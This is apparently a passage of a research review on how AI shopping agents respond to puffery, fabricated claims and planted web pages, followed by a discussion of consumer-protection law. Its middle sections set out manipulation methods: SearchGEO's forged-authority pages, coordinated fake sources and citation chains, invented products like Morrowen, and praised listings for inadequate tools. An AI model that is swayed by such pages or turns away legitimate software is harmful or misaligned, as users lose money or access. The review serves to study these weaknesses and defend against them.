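The December version of the study by Allouah and colleagues describes markets served by agents as volatile. In an earlier update, Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. After such a switch, sellers could lose or gain many customers overnight without changing their products, prices or descriptions.

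A test from November 2026 suggests that many agents still fall for bad offers. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) sent nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips, and they bought an "obviously fake deal" on 37% of them, though Claude Opus never did. The dispute over bestseller badges matters less here, since a fake deal gives an agent no good reason to buy. But an agent might have chosen the same product without the fake discount, so the 37% alone does not show how many purchases the deal caused. The differences between models are easier to interpret, because if one model can avoid the deal every time, doing so is within the ability of current AI.

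Current chatbots also sometimes recommend fake shops. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a study in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it.

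Agents make poor purchases for other reasons too. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test in which the payments company Visa sent each of 22 agents on 15 shopping trips. A simulated customer volunteered only part of the information about what they needed, so the agents had to find out the rest. The agents succeeded about 57% of the time overall, and the best two, from Google and Meta, succeeded 82% of the time. The test did not measure resistance to advertising, but an agent that fails to ask what its user needs has little to choose by except ratings, badges and praise.

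The effort of finding information also affects agents' choices. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an experiment in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma tested eight models in a simulated shop. The models were less likely to choose the product with the lowest unit price when they received a vague instruction and had to pay an artificial cost to inspect product details. This suggests that agents can have the limited attention that puffery depends on in Bao, Dukes and Xiao's model, although the experiment varied the cost of inspection, not the amount of praise.

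## Do models tell empty praise from checkable claims?

Under advertising law, buyers are expected to ignore "the most immersive sound you will ever hear" but can rely on "chosen by over 100,000 customers". If language models already made this distinction, an agent would need no instruction about puffery. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree on whether they do. In one, empty praise was worth about 1% of a product's price to GPT-4o, while some specific claims were worth about 20%. In the other, praise without checkable content influenced models' choices about as much as a technical specification did.

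### What a sentence is worth in money

The share of trials in which a model picks a praised product cannot exceed 100%, so two sentences of praise that both bring it close to that limit will look about equally persuasive even if one is much stronger. To get around this, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, raised the price of the praised product until the model chose it only half the time. They call the extra price at that point the sentence's price-equivalent.

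In one trial, the model sees two pairs of noise-cancelling headphones, the Aeris ANC-700 and the Voltic Studio One. Both cost $129.99, run for up to 30 hours and have a rating of 4.4 from 4,400 customers, but one description ends with an extra sentence. The researchers ask the model which product it would recommend, and it must answer "Left" or "Right". They then repeat the question with the product with that sentence costing 2% more, then 4%, and so on up to 26%. Each product carries the sentence in half of the trials and appears first in half, so a tendency to pick the first option does not favour the product with the sentence.

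The price-equivalent is the smallest price premium, in percent, at which the model chooses the praised product over the other in half of trials or fewer. If a model chose the praised headphones 60% of the time at a 12% premium and 40% of the time at an 18% premium, a straight line between those points would put the price-equivalent at 15%. With six pairs of headphones, eight prices and 24 repetitions, testing one sentence takes 1,152 trials. The whole audit used 113,472 trials on seven models and included coffee machines as a second product category.

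The table gives the headphone results for two models, with the category that American law would probably assign to each sentence.

| Added sentence | Likely legal category | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A product that people love." | Puffery | 1.1% | – |
| "A popular choice." | Puffery | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | Objective claim | 2.0% | 0 or less |
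| "Only a few left in stock." | Objective claim | 1.6% | 0 or less |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | Objective claim | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | Objective claim | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | Objective claim | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | Establishment claim | 19.8% | 1.6% |

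GPT-4o's choices only partly match the law's distinction between puffery and claims that require proof. On a $130 pair of headphones, "A product that people love" offset about $1.40 of extra price, while the claim about experts offset about $26. Both vague sentences had little effect and the three most valuable claims all require proof, but three objective claims also had little effect. Buecheler and colleagues treat anything below 3% of the price as too small for their method to resolve, so there was no measurable difference between "over 1,000 customers" and empty praise. The same sales records would prove or disprove all three customer counts, yet the price increases they offset ranged from 1.3% to 21.4%.

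GPT-4o may have had a good reason to ignore the smallest count. The Aeris and Voltic cards already show 4,400 ratings, so a reader can infer that thousands of people bought each product, and "over 1,000" adds nothing. A count of 10,000 is new information, but the two stronger sentences also contain "best-selling" and "#1", so the number may not account for the whole jump.

Another test changed a claim's wording but not its information or checkability. One card said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Both state the same fact, which could be checked against the seller's returns records. GPT-4o still recommended the first product until it cost 22.3% more, so the positive wording influenced it as much as a claim of 100,000 customers did. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had no preference between the two cards, and GPT-4o had none between "25% of shoppers" and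 "1 in 4 shoppers".

The effect of the expert line also depended on the experts' field. When the researchers put "Recommended by audio experts" on a coffee machine, its price-equivalent for GPT-4o was 1.9%, against 21.6% for "Recommended by coffee experts". Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that outputs a choice with probabilities instead of text, never chose the coffee machine recommended by audio experts in 144 trials at equal prices. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports a related pattern in scientific, legal and medical multiple-choice questions, where models were more likely to follow an endorsed answer when the endorser had more expertise. It is sensible to look for relevant expertise, but it doesn't prove the claim. The coffee experts are as anonymous as the audio experts, and neither line specifies what they tested.

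### Why Claude's prices are lower

Every sentence in the table had a lower price-equivalent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for GPT-4o, and Claude chose the product with "only a few left" in only 19% of trials at equal prices. A low price-equivalent can mean that a sentence has little appeal to the model or that the model is very sensitive to price. Amazon's Nova Micro, by contrast, chose the more expensive of two identical headphones 44% of the time when the prices differed by 10%. Its preference for the best-selling product at more than double the price therefore mostly reflects indifference to price.

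Buecheler and colleagues attribute Claude's low figure for the expert line to its sensitivity to price. Price sensitivity cannot explain the gap between Claude and GPT-4o, because when one of two identical headphones cost 10% more, both models chose it only about 1% of the time. The line itself seems to have influenced Claude less, since at equal prices Claude chose the recommended product in 75% of trials and GPT-4o chose it in all of them.

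None of these percentages is exact. Claude's pooled price-equivalent for "over 10,000 customers" is 1.8%, but across the six pairs of headphones it ranged from zero to more than 26%, with a median of 10%. For GPT-4o, rewording the question changed the price-equivalents of the strongest sentences by up to about eight percentage points. The four popularity claims kept the same order under every wording.

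### Praise in tool listings

Agents also choose software tools, such as weather services and email senders, from directories where providers write their own listings. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether praise in a listing changes which tool an agent calls. In the main experiments, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, received a user's request and two listings and had to call one of the tools. Wang fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

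Both listings contained the same plain description of what the tool does. To one of them Wang could add praise or a specification, with neutral filler sentences to keep the lengths equal. The praise came in four kinds:

- superlatives, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool"
- popularity, such as "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers"
- authority, such as "Vouched for by well-known software architects"
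- promised outcomes, such as "Leave your users delighted"

A script confirmed that no phrase contained numbers, units or words about capabilities. The specification was a verifiable technical detail, such as a 9 km forecast grid.

All four kinds of praise together raised the share of picks by about 43 percentage points, from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. A single superlative raised it by 31 points for nano and 39 for mini, and the specification raised it by about as much (28 and 40 points). Wang then ran the analysis once on three applications set aside for this test. The combined praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, but no single kind had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests. This test was small and could have missed effects of 16 points or more.

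Wang's category of praise includes more than puffery. "Vouched for by well-known software architects" is a factual claim that such people endorsed the tool, and the FTC would expect the provider to be able to support it. The 43 points therefore combine the effects of puffery and unsupported endorsements. The superlative isolates the effect of puffery better, though Wang calls all of these results provisional because human raters have not finished judging which phrases someone could verify.

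The specification may also have been a weak reason to choose the listing. A user who wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow may not need the grid resolution, and the other listing gave no figure to compare it with. A model might have given the specification only moderate weight because it was not very relevant, rather than because the model missed that it could be checked.

In an earlier exploratory experiment with four models, Wang added invented statistics and endorsements to a listing that already contained puffery. Compared with a plain structured description, the models chose the listing with puffery alone in 83% of trials and the listing with puffery and invented claims in 81%. This does not show that models are immune to made-up numbers, because DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini already chose puffery alone in 96% to 98% of trials, which left almost no room for an increase.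 GPT-5.4-mini's share fell to 84% when the invented claims were added. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model with room for an increase, went from 41% to 47%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Wang also attached the praise to tools that could not do the job. Neither model in the main experiments ever picked such a tool when its limit was a region or a language. For example, they never called a praised weather tool that covered only the United States for a forecast in Nairobi. But when the limit was a number, praise raised nano's picks of the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. This table shows three of the applications for nano.

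| Request | Limit of the praised tool | Limit of the other tool | Picks of the inadequate tool without praise | With praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| 15 web sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% | 68% |
| An email to 120 people | 3 recipients | 500 recipients | 0% | 20% |

These objective limits determined whether the tool could do what the user asked. Nano was given the limits but often chose the praised tool anyway. Errors were most common when the model had to convert units or detect a small shortfall, but Wang made this comparison after seeing the data, and six applications with numeric limits are too few to establish the cause. Putting the limits in separate fields reduced nano's errors. In the held-out applications, nano's picks of the inadequate tool rose from 5% to 31%, and mini never chose it.

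### Can both results be right?

The two studies' results are closer when put on the same scale. Wang counted picks between otherwise equally good tools, similar to the first step of the price audit, before any price rises. At that step, GPT-4o chose the option described as "A popular choice" in 67% of trials, 17 points above an even split. Wang's nearest phrase, "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers", raised picks by 18 points for nano and 16 for mini. Unlike Wang, the audit then raised the price, and a 0.7% increase cancelled the phrase's advantage.

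Similarly, GPT-4o chose the headphones with the printed serial number in 99% of trials at equal prices, but no longer preferred them once they cost 2% more. Choice rates can even rank two claims in the wrong order of strength. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product labelled "Only a few left in stock" in 95% of trials and the one labelled "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" in 72%, yet the second claim was worth about fourteen times as much. So a superlative and a specification that win equally often in Wang's experiment may still differ greatly in strength. Neither study tested this, because Wang's tools had no prices and the audit did not include a bare superlative such as "world-class".

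The results on numeric limits do not fit the idea that praise only breaks ties, because a tool that cannot send the newsletter is plainly worse than one that can. Perhaps nano treated the tools as equal because it failed to work out that one was inadequate, whereas two dollar prices are easy to compare. Its 50% error rate on the file request without praise supports this, since guessing would produce the same rate. But nano made no errors on the email request until Wang added the praise, so difficulty with the numbers cannot be the whole explanation.

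Differences between models explain some of the disagreement. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their results for it largely agree. In an exploratory experiment by Wang, no single kind of praise moved its choices by more than three points, and in the audit it chose "A popular choice" 54% of the time. GPT-4o appeared in only one of Wang's experiments, where it chose more promotional listings at rates ranging from one point below an even split to 27 above. Those listings were also longer and contained words about capabilities, so the figures don't isolate the effect of praise. Nobody has measured the effect of individual sentences on the two small models that produced Wang's main results. All of these models are older or smaller than today's best, and neither study shows how the strongest current models behave.

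The type of product, headphones or software, may also matter. The headphone cards showed a rating from thousands of customers, so vague praise had little to add. The tool listings had no ratings, and in many trials praise was the only meaningful difference between listings. Testing this would require putting the same phrases in both kinds of listing and giving them to the same model, which neither study did.

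A third study supports the audit's finding that specific evidence can strongly influence a model's choice even when it is made up. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to choose between skincare from a famous brand and an invented brand with identical specifications. The models chose the invented brand about 4% of the time, but 73% of the time when its description cited clinical evidence that did not exist. Chu and Hou estimated that the false evidence had the same effect as a rating 0.17 stars higher or a price 15.3% lower. This estimate is rougher than the audit's because they compared separate experiments and did not set the false evidence against a lower price within a single choice. Scarcity and other pressure to buy had little effect.

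Claude's resistance in that study depended on tone. Claude chose the invented brand 55% of the time when the evidence was moderately worded, but only 9% of the time with the most aggressive version. Adding customer testimonials to the moderate evidence lowered the 55% to 21%. GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand more often as the claims became stronger. The evidence was false in every version, so Claude was reacting to how it sounded, and a dishonest seller could learn to write in the moderate tone.

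### Sorting claims and weighing them

Neither study provides evidence that models considered whether a claim could be checked or who would be responsible if it were false. GPT-4o set very different prices on claims that the same records could verify, and it put a high price on the opinion of experts it could not identify. The models in Wang's study did not favor a verifiable specification over a superlative. The models in these trials had no information about who the seller was or what consequences the seller would face for a false claim, so the trials cannot show whether models would use that information.

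Models can separate specific claims from vague ones when asked. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 read descriptions of real data tools and mark which of twelve facts, such as a product's price or rating, each tool was described as able to return. They told the models to ignore vague phrases such as "all product data". The two models agreed on 97% of decisions for Amazon tools and 99% for Instagram tools. Both models could be wrong when they agree, but the result suggests that current models find this task easy.

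That ability does not let an agent judge whether a specific claim is true. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted as buyers and chose tools from their descriptions alone, while AI agents working for the sellers rewrote the descriptions to attract more buyers. Tang and colleagues had run every tool to find out which ones could answer each question. With four of the five seller models, most added claims were accurate and the buyers did about as well as before. The fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, filled the descriptions with specific claims that the tools' output contradicted, and the buyers' success on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to chance. One tool that could answer none of the questions attracted buyers whenever its description presented it as a product scraper, a program that collects product data.

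The buyers in that market could not check a claim or see who had made it, so even a careful model would have had little basis for judging claims. Models can take a seller's motives into account when the task spells them out, though not always well. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), buyers running on GPT-5.1 avoided sellers who could cheat them, even those who would have gained nothing by cheating. As a result, they made fewer deals than people do in similar experiments. A shop page doesn't describe the seller's incentives as that task did.

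Using a larger model may not be enough to solve the problem. In *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), no model consistently filtered out untrustworthy text, and larger models did not always do better than smaller ones. More recent results are more encouraging, but they come from an easier test. *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had models review refund and insurance requests in which a label marked the customer's statements as unverified, whereas an agent on a shop page has to work out for itself which statements to distrust. Emotional appeals and arguments without new facts barely changed the models' decisions, but an invented fact swayed several of them. GPT-6.1-Sol approved none of the requests it should have refused.

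To test whether models consider who would answer for a claim, researchers would need to keep the wording the same and change only what the seller stands to lose. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market that could be used for this, where sellers can back a claim of high quality with a bond. In its theoretical equilibrium, sellers post the bond only for true claims, and buyers reject any claim of high quality without one. On the headphone page, the same test would compare "40-hour battery" from a shop that has put money behind the figure with the same words from a shop that has not.

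## Where does the legal distinction fail against text written to deceive?

The distinction between puffery and objective claims is useful to an agent when a false specific claim is riskier for a seller than vague praise. People who write pages to deceive agents can often escape that risk. They can invent details, post fake reviews that look independent and disappear before anyone complains. They can also mislead without stating anything false. It is unclear whether the law protects a buyer when software read the page instead of the buyer.

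### Invented details

Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, tested how AI systems handle made-up facts about a business. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes the creation of Xarumei, a fictional maker of luxury paperweights, with a website that took about an hour to build. Makosiewicz then asked eight AI products 56 questions, many of which contained a false premise, such as that a celebrity had endorsed the paperweights.

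At first the website was the only source. ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 answered 53 or 54 of the questions acceptably, and Gemini often did not treat the company as real. Makosiewicz then added an official FAQ in which the company denied some rumours and declined to give production or revenue figures. A glossy blog post, a Reddit session with a supposed insider, and a Medium article posing as an investigation went up at the same time. These three fake sources contradicted each other and the FAQ but were full of names, places and numbers, such as "634 units in 2023".

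Gemini and Perplexity now repeated planted falsehoods in about 37% to 39% of their answers. The two ChatGPT models did so in under 7% of theirs and cited the FAQ in 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated none, but it also used none of the sources and kept answering that the brand did not exist.

A lawyer would call "634 units in 2023" an objective claim, while the refusal in the FAQ to give a figure contains no claim to weigh. An agent that trusted specific, checkable statements more would therefore have believed the fakes. A liar can invent any figure, including those an honest writer doesn't know or won't publish.

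Roger Montti, who writes about search marketing, disputed Makosiewicz's conclusion that the most detailed story wins even if it is false. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, he argued that Xarumei had no history or outside recognition, so there was no more reason to believe its website than the Medium article. Montti also counted 49 of the 56 questions as leading because they assumed things like a defect rate. Both objections are sound. One person wrote all four sources about a company that did not exist, so the models had almost no true information to choose over the false.

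Despite these objections, detail is still not a reliable sign of truth. Montti himself says the models favoured whichever text supplied an answer. If a real but little-known company keeps its sales figures private, the models could favour an invented figure in the same way.

Specific claims at least give an agent something to look up. When Makosiewicz asked about the company's workshop in Nova City, California, GPT-5 replied that there is no such place. The Medium article correctly said that Nova City was fictional but then falsely placed the company in Portland, Oregon, and Gemini repeated both claims. A checkable detail protects an agent only if the agent checks it against a source the liar does not control, and no outside source could have confirmed or refuted the figure of 634 units.

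### A deodorant that did not exist

*Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work* describes how the marketer Deana Burke invented a product in July 2026 to fit a question that few pages answered. Burke paid $11.25 for a web address, spent about an hour building a three-page site for a natural deodorant called Morrowen, and published one post on the newsletter platform Substack. Burke used no fake reviews and left the project alone for 30 days.

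After three weeks, ChatGPT with web search began to recommend Morrowen. It listed the deodorant first in all four answers to questions about skin irritation from baking soda and magnesium. According to Dataiads, which sells services to online retailers, Morrowen appeared in one of those answers directly above a clinically tested brand that carries the National Eczema Association's seal.

Four answers to two questions are weak evidence. In another test of AI recommendations, reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), roughly half of the suggested brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice. Morrowen also never appeared in the answers to 13 broader questions, such as which deodorant is best, where the established brand Native came first 99 times out of 180. With web search off, ChatGPT did not mention Morrowen. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI*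 (2026) reports that other chatbots also recommended it, but according to both fuller accounts, Claude and Gemini never did.

The fake product seems to have worked where it had little competition. Its pages described a deodorant made without baking soda and with magnesium and colloidal oatmeal. These are objective claims about ingredients, which were the subject of the question. But the legal distinction presupposes that the product exists, and an agent that starts by sorting claims doesn't check whether it does.

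An agent could look for a product in a register such as Google Shopping before it reads any description. Dataiads points out that Google Shopping accepts only listings with a product identifier, a price, stock and a merchant who is responsible for the sale. This check would have caught Morrowen, but it would not catch a false battery figure for real headphones.

### Manufactured agreement and forged authority

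Agents often look for several sources that agree, or for one that seems authoritative, and a deceiver can supply both. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works, using a test system they call SearchGEO. The name refers to generative engine optimization, which means writing pages so that AI answers will use them.

The researchers wrote 44 requests for a recommendation, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer IT (password managers and antivirus software, for example). For each request they chose a brand for the attacker to promote, and replaced any invented name that turned out to belong to a real product. The agents used a search program that returned up to ten real Google results. Each of 13 models handled every request seven times, once with the results unaltered and six times with fabricated pages promoting the brand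 in place of either the top result or the top three. That makes 308 cases per model, of which 264 are attacks.

The attack success rate, the share of attack cases in which the final answer recommended the attacker's brand, ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. No model recommended the brand in the clean runs, once the researchers had corrected one wrong label by hand, so the planted pages caused the recommendations.

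Success rates varied widely across the six kinds of attack. This table gives the average rate for all 13 models and the rates for four of them, in percent.

| What the attacker planted | All 13 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order hidden in the page's code | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| False evidence hidden in the same places | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 18.2 |
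| A false search summary above a neutral page | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| One page with forged authority | 14.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 27.3 |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 52.3 | 72.7 |
| An authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 50.0 | 65.9 |

Hidden instructions almost never worked. On Gemini 3 Flash, text hidden in the same places was eight times as effective when it gave a false finding instead of an instruction. Developers have trained models to refuse instructions from web pages, and these figures suggest that the training works, but a false finding contains no instruction to refuse.

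The type of request also mattered. Across all models, the chain of citations succeeded in 65.7% of consumer IT cases and 18.2% of finance cases. Of the four request types, consumer IT is the closest to ordinary shopping.

In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted pages. When the pages seemed independent, the success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single institutional-looking page made no real difference, and neither did its place in the list of results. The model in effect ignored the copies, as it should, but it treated three differently worded pages by one author as three independent sources, although together they deserve hardly more belief than one.

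American rules on endorsements and disguised advertising forbid most of this if a seller is behind it, but they do not help a reader recognise a forged page. An agent that assumed people obey these rules would be easier to fool, because it would expect a recommendation from what looks like a research institute to have proof behind it.

Forged authority also works outside commerce. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes posting preprints, papers that no journal has yet reviewed, about an invented condition called bixonimania. The papers listed a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city, so one search for the university would have exposed them. A chatbot asked about symptoms eventually suggested bixonimania after ruling out other explanations.

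In 15.0% of the unsuccessful cases with a chain of citations, the answer still moved clearly towards the attacker's brand compared with the clean run. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted this way in 8 of its 264 cases. The models also overrated their own corrupted answers. On consumer IT questions, they gave those answers an average credibility of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate model that was not told about the attack gave them 0.30.

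Claude's perfect score shows that a model can resist manufactured agreement. It often flagged the planted pages as apparently coordinated and answered from the remaining results, rather than sorting claims into puffery and fact. GPT-5.4-mini scored nearly as well with fewer searches (1.4 per case, against Claude's 2.3), apparently because it relied on information from its training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most, almost five times per case, and still recommended the attacker's brand in 9.1% of attacks, so looking at more pages does not by itself protect a model.

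Prior knowledge also runs out. Chen and colleagues tried the three-page attack on add-ons for AI agents, where a successful recommendation ends in a command to install the attacker's software. Claude accepted none of 18 invented add-ons. GPT-5.4-mini, which had fallen for 2 of 264 attacks in the main test, accepted 17, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. The add-ons belonged to new products that a model may know little about, which could explain the reversal. (Claude's caution had a price, because it also turned away legitimate software.)

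Real attackers would succeed less often than these figures suggest, because the test guaranteed that the agent's first search returned the planted pages. On the live web, attackers would have to get their pages into the search results themselves. GPT-5.4-mini also wrote the fake pages and judged the answers, while being one of the models tested. The researchers found no sign that this distorted the results. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with every verdict in a sample, and rewriting some of the fake pages with Claude changed at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's 308 cases. All of the models are older than today's best.

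### Sellers nobody can reach in time

Fines deter only sellers who can be found, and a specific claim loses much of its value if even a modest share of sellers are unreachable. Chatbots already send shoppers to such sellers. The risky sites in the Podqi study that Landymore describes included imitations of real retailers, revived versions of defunct ones and shops selling knock-offs. The study covered 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). Scam sites were most likely to displace smaller brands and were especially likely to appear in answers to questions about a brand's regional website.

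According to Android Authority, the retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its competitor Next absorbed it. Shoppers kept looking for the old website, so fraudsters built convincing copies, some of which appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. People who ordered from the copies lost their money and exposed their payment details.

Neither the threat of fines nor the risk of a damaged reputation deters a cloned shop, because it trades on a well-known brand's reputation instead of its own. The lie harms the reputation of the real company, or in this case of a company that no longer exists.

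Sellers within reach of the law can still profit before a penalty arrives, because false text can spread within a day and regulators need far longer to investigate a claim. Early in 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an invented hot-dog championship for technology journalists and listed himself among the winners. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries were citing it in less than 24 hours. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in a public collection of AI incidents, records the episode. Because the FTC seldom announces an investigation before it ends, an agent will rarely know that one has begun.

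Suppose a shop earns $2,000 a day from a false battery claim and a regulator takes 60 days to fine it $50,000. The shop still keeps $70,000. If it closes after 30 days and the regulator cannot find its owner, the owner keeps all $60,000. Agents make such deception more profitable if they quickly bring a seller many customers, because the seller then earns more before the fine.

Card payments offer a faster penalty. *Consumer Agents* (Van Loo, 2026), an article on the law of consumers' helpers, gives as an example the American rule that credit card companies must let customers dispute a charge, for instance when goods are defective. The card company must investigate and may withhold the merchant's money in the meantime. This can hurt a seller whom no court could find, because the payment passes through a company the law can reach.

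Reversing the payment works well when a parcel never arrives, but less well when a battery falls short of its advertised 25 hours, because the user may not notice for months or may not think the shortfall is worth a dispute. It also does nothing about stolen payment details. An agent can reasonably take more risk with an unknown shop when its user could reverse the payment, but this only limits the loss from a false claim and doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

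### True sentences that mislead together

A seller can also deceive an agent with nothing but true statements. Suppose the headphone page lists these three lines in a row:

- "40-hour battery"
- "active noise cancellation"
- "tested by an independent laboratory"

The headphones do have noise cancellation, their battery lasts 40 hours with it off, and a laboratory tested the electrical safety of the charging circuit. A reader will still probably conclude that a laboratory measured 40 hours of battery life with noise cancellation on.

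Courts and regulators deal with this by judging the net impression of the whole advertisement, as the Fifth Circuit did with Papa John's true statements about dough and tomatoes. An agent that sorts a page's sentences one by one loses this protection. It would label all three headphone lines as objective, find each one true and recommend the product.

People who set out to deceive use true statements on purpose. Chen and colleagues told the model that wrote their fabricated pages to keep the background facts verifiable and falsify only the claim about the promoted brand. The Medium article about Xarumei gained credibility by exposing other sources' lies. An agent that confirms ten of a page's eleven statements may decide that the page is reliable and accept the eleventh, the only one the seller needed it to believe.

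This part of advertising law is more useful to an agent than the puffery rule. The agent can ask what the page as a whole suggests about the user's requirement, then check whether any sentence states it. The headphone page never states the battery life with noise cancellation on, so the agent could search for that figure or tell the user that the seller does not provide it.

Some evidence suggests that models can do part of this. The FTC considers a misleading headline above accurate text likely to deceive people. A false search summary above a neutral page is similar, but it succeeded in only 1.2% of Chen and colleagues' cases. That figure may overstate the models' resistance, since one line about an unknown brand is weak evidence in any form. The reworded articles in FramingBench, by contrast, swayed every model.

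Net impression is also harder to establish when each reader sees a different page. In Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), the law professor Lauren Willis warns that sellers can now divide consumers into small groups and deceive each one slightly differently. Ceren Canal Aruoba, a consultant, expects courts to rely more on surveys and other data as the groups shrink. But when a shop generates a page in reply to one agent's query, only that agent sees it, so there is nobody else to survey. An investigator could run the same model on the page many times, which isn't possible with a human customer, but only if someone has kept a copy of the page.

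### Can a seller deceive a machine?

Deception law is based on what a reasonable person would understand, and how it applies to software is unsettled. Much may depend on whether the false claim reaches a person. If the agent repeats "40-hour battery" to its user, who then approves the purchase, a person has relied on the claim, and existing rules fit fairly well. If the agent buys without asking and reports only the model and the price, the user never sees the claim but wrongly believes that the headphones meet the 30-hour condition. If the seller put the figure in text that only software can read, reading the page could not have misled an ordinary customer.

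In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (2026), the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue that false advertising statutes, disclosure rules and trademark law all rest on the premise that somewhere in the transaction "a person is deliberating". They write that this premise may collapse when an agent shops. Their proposals mainly concern whoever controls the agent. They want audited labels that show which sources an agent consults and which sellers it favours, a right for users to move their preferences to a competing agent, and a switch to turn off the automation.

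Those measures would help more when an agent secretly serves a retailer than when a stranger's fake page misleads an agent that serves its user. Bartholomew is fairly optimistic about the second danger and told Bloomberg Law that agents could help people avoid tricks such as "trending now" labels and prices ending in 99 cents. The ABxLab results give reason to doubt this for "trending now" labels, because a sentence calling a product a best seller was among the most effective in that study.

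Van Loo traces the gap in the law to the 1930s, when Congress strengthened the unions that helped workers and the stockbrokers who helped investors, but paid no attention to who might help consumers. In 1938 it gave the FTC power over unfair and deceptive practices, and consumer law has since concentrated on the business and the buyer. Van Loo would have lawmakers stop large companies from shutting out consumers' helpers and, in some cases, hold those helpers to a higher duty, such as a fiduciary's. Van Loo argues that people may trust an agent too much because it seems to be on their side.

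A duty of loyalty could matter for fake pages as well. The person behind a fake shop may be impossible to find, but the law can usually reach the company that supplies the agent. If that company were liable for an agent that believed obvious fakes, it would have a reason to prevent this. Willis is sceptical of any solution that has consumers acquire technology to fight technology, and predicts that "the businesses are going to win". Willis would prefer something like a building code for websites, with standard features such as a recognisable cancellation button.

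Users may currently have little claim against the company behind the agent. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, makes this point in comments on an FTC proposal about accuracy in AI systems. Deception requires a misleading representation, omission or practice, and ICLE notes that the large AI companies don't promise perfect accuracy. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic's terms tell users not to act on outputs without confirming them independently. ICLE wants the FTC to narrow its proposal, so it has an interest in reading these disclaimers generously. Even so, a user whose agent trusted a fake shop may be unable to reach the seller, and may find that the agent's maker never promised accuracy.

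Trademark lawyers face a similar problem, because infringement usually depends on whether consumers are likely to confuse two brands. IPWatchdog's *AI Chatbots and Trademark Confusion* (2026) takes a view unfavourable to brand owners in its subtitle, "No Human Means No Confusion, and No Confusion Means No Case". Managing IP's *Agentic AI* takes a less drastic view, that the relevant consumer is probably the person who wrote the prompt, who may be confused only when the wrong product arrives. The UK Supreme Court has accepted that confusion after a sale can count. De Amstalden and Schafer's *When Brand Distinctiveness is in the AI of the Beholder* raises the possibility of treating the machines, or rather their developers, as a second, equally important audience.

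Some regulators have begun with the opposite case, in which a business uses an agent to deal with its customers. In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law in Britain, published guidance that holds a company responsible if its agent does something illegal (CMA, 2026). *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, by the law firm RPC, summarises the message as the same obligations for human and AI staff. The FTC proposal that ICLE criticises likewise concerns AI companies and their users. *Consumer Law for AI Agents* (Busch, 2025) examines the broader question of whether current EU consumer law is ready for agents that buy on their own.

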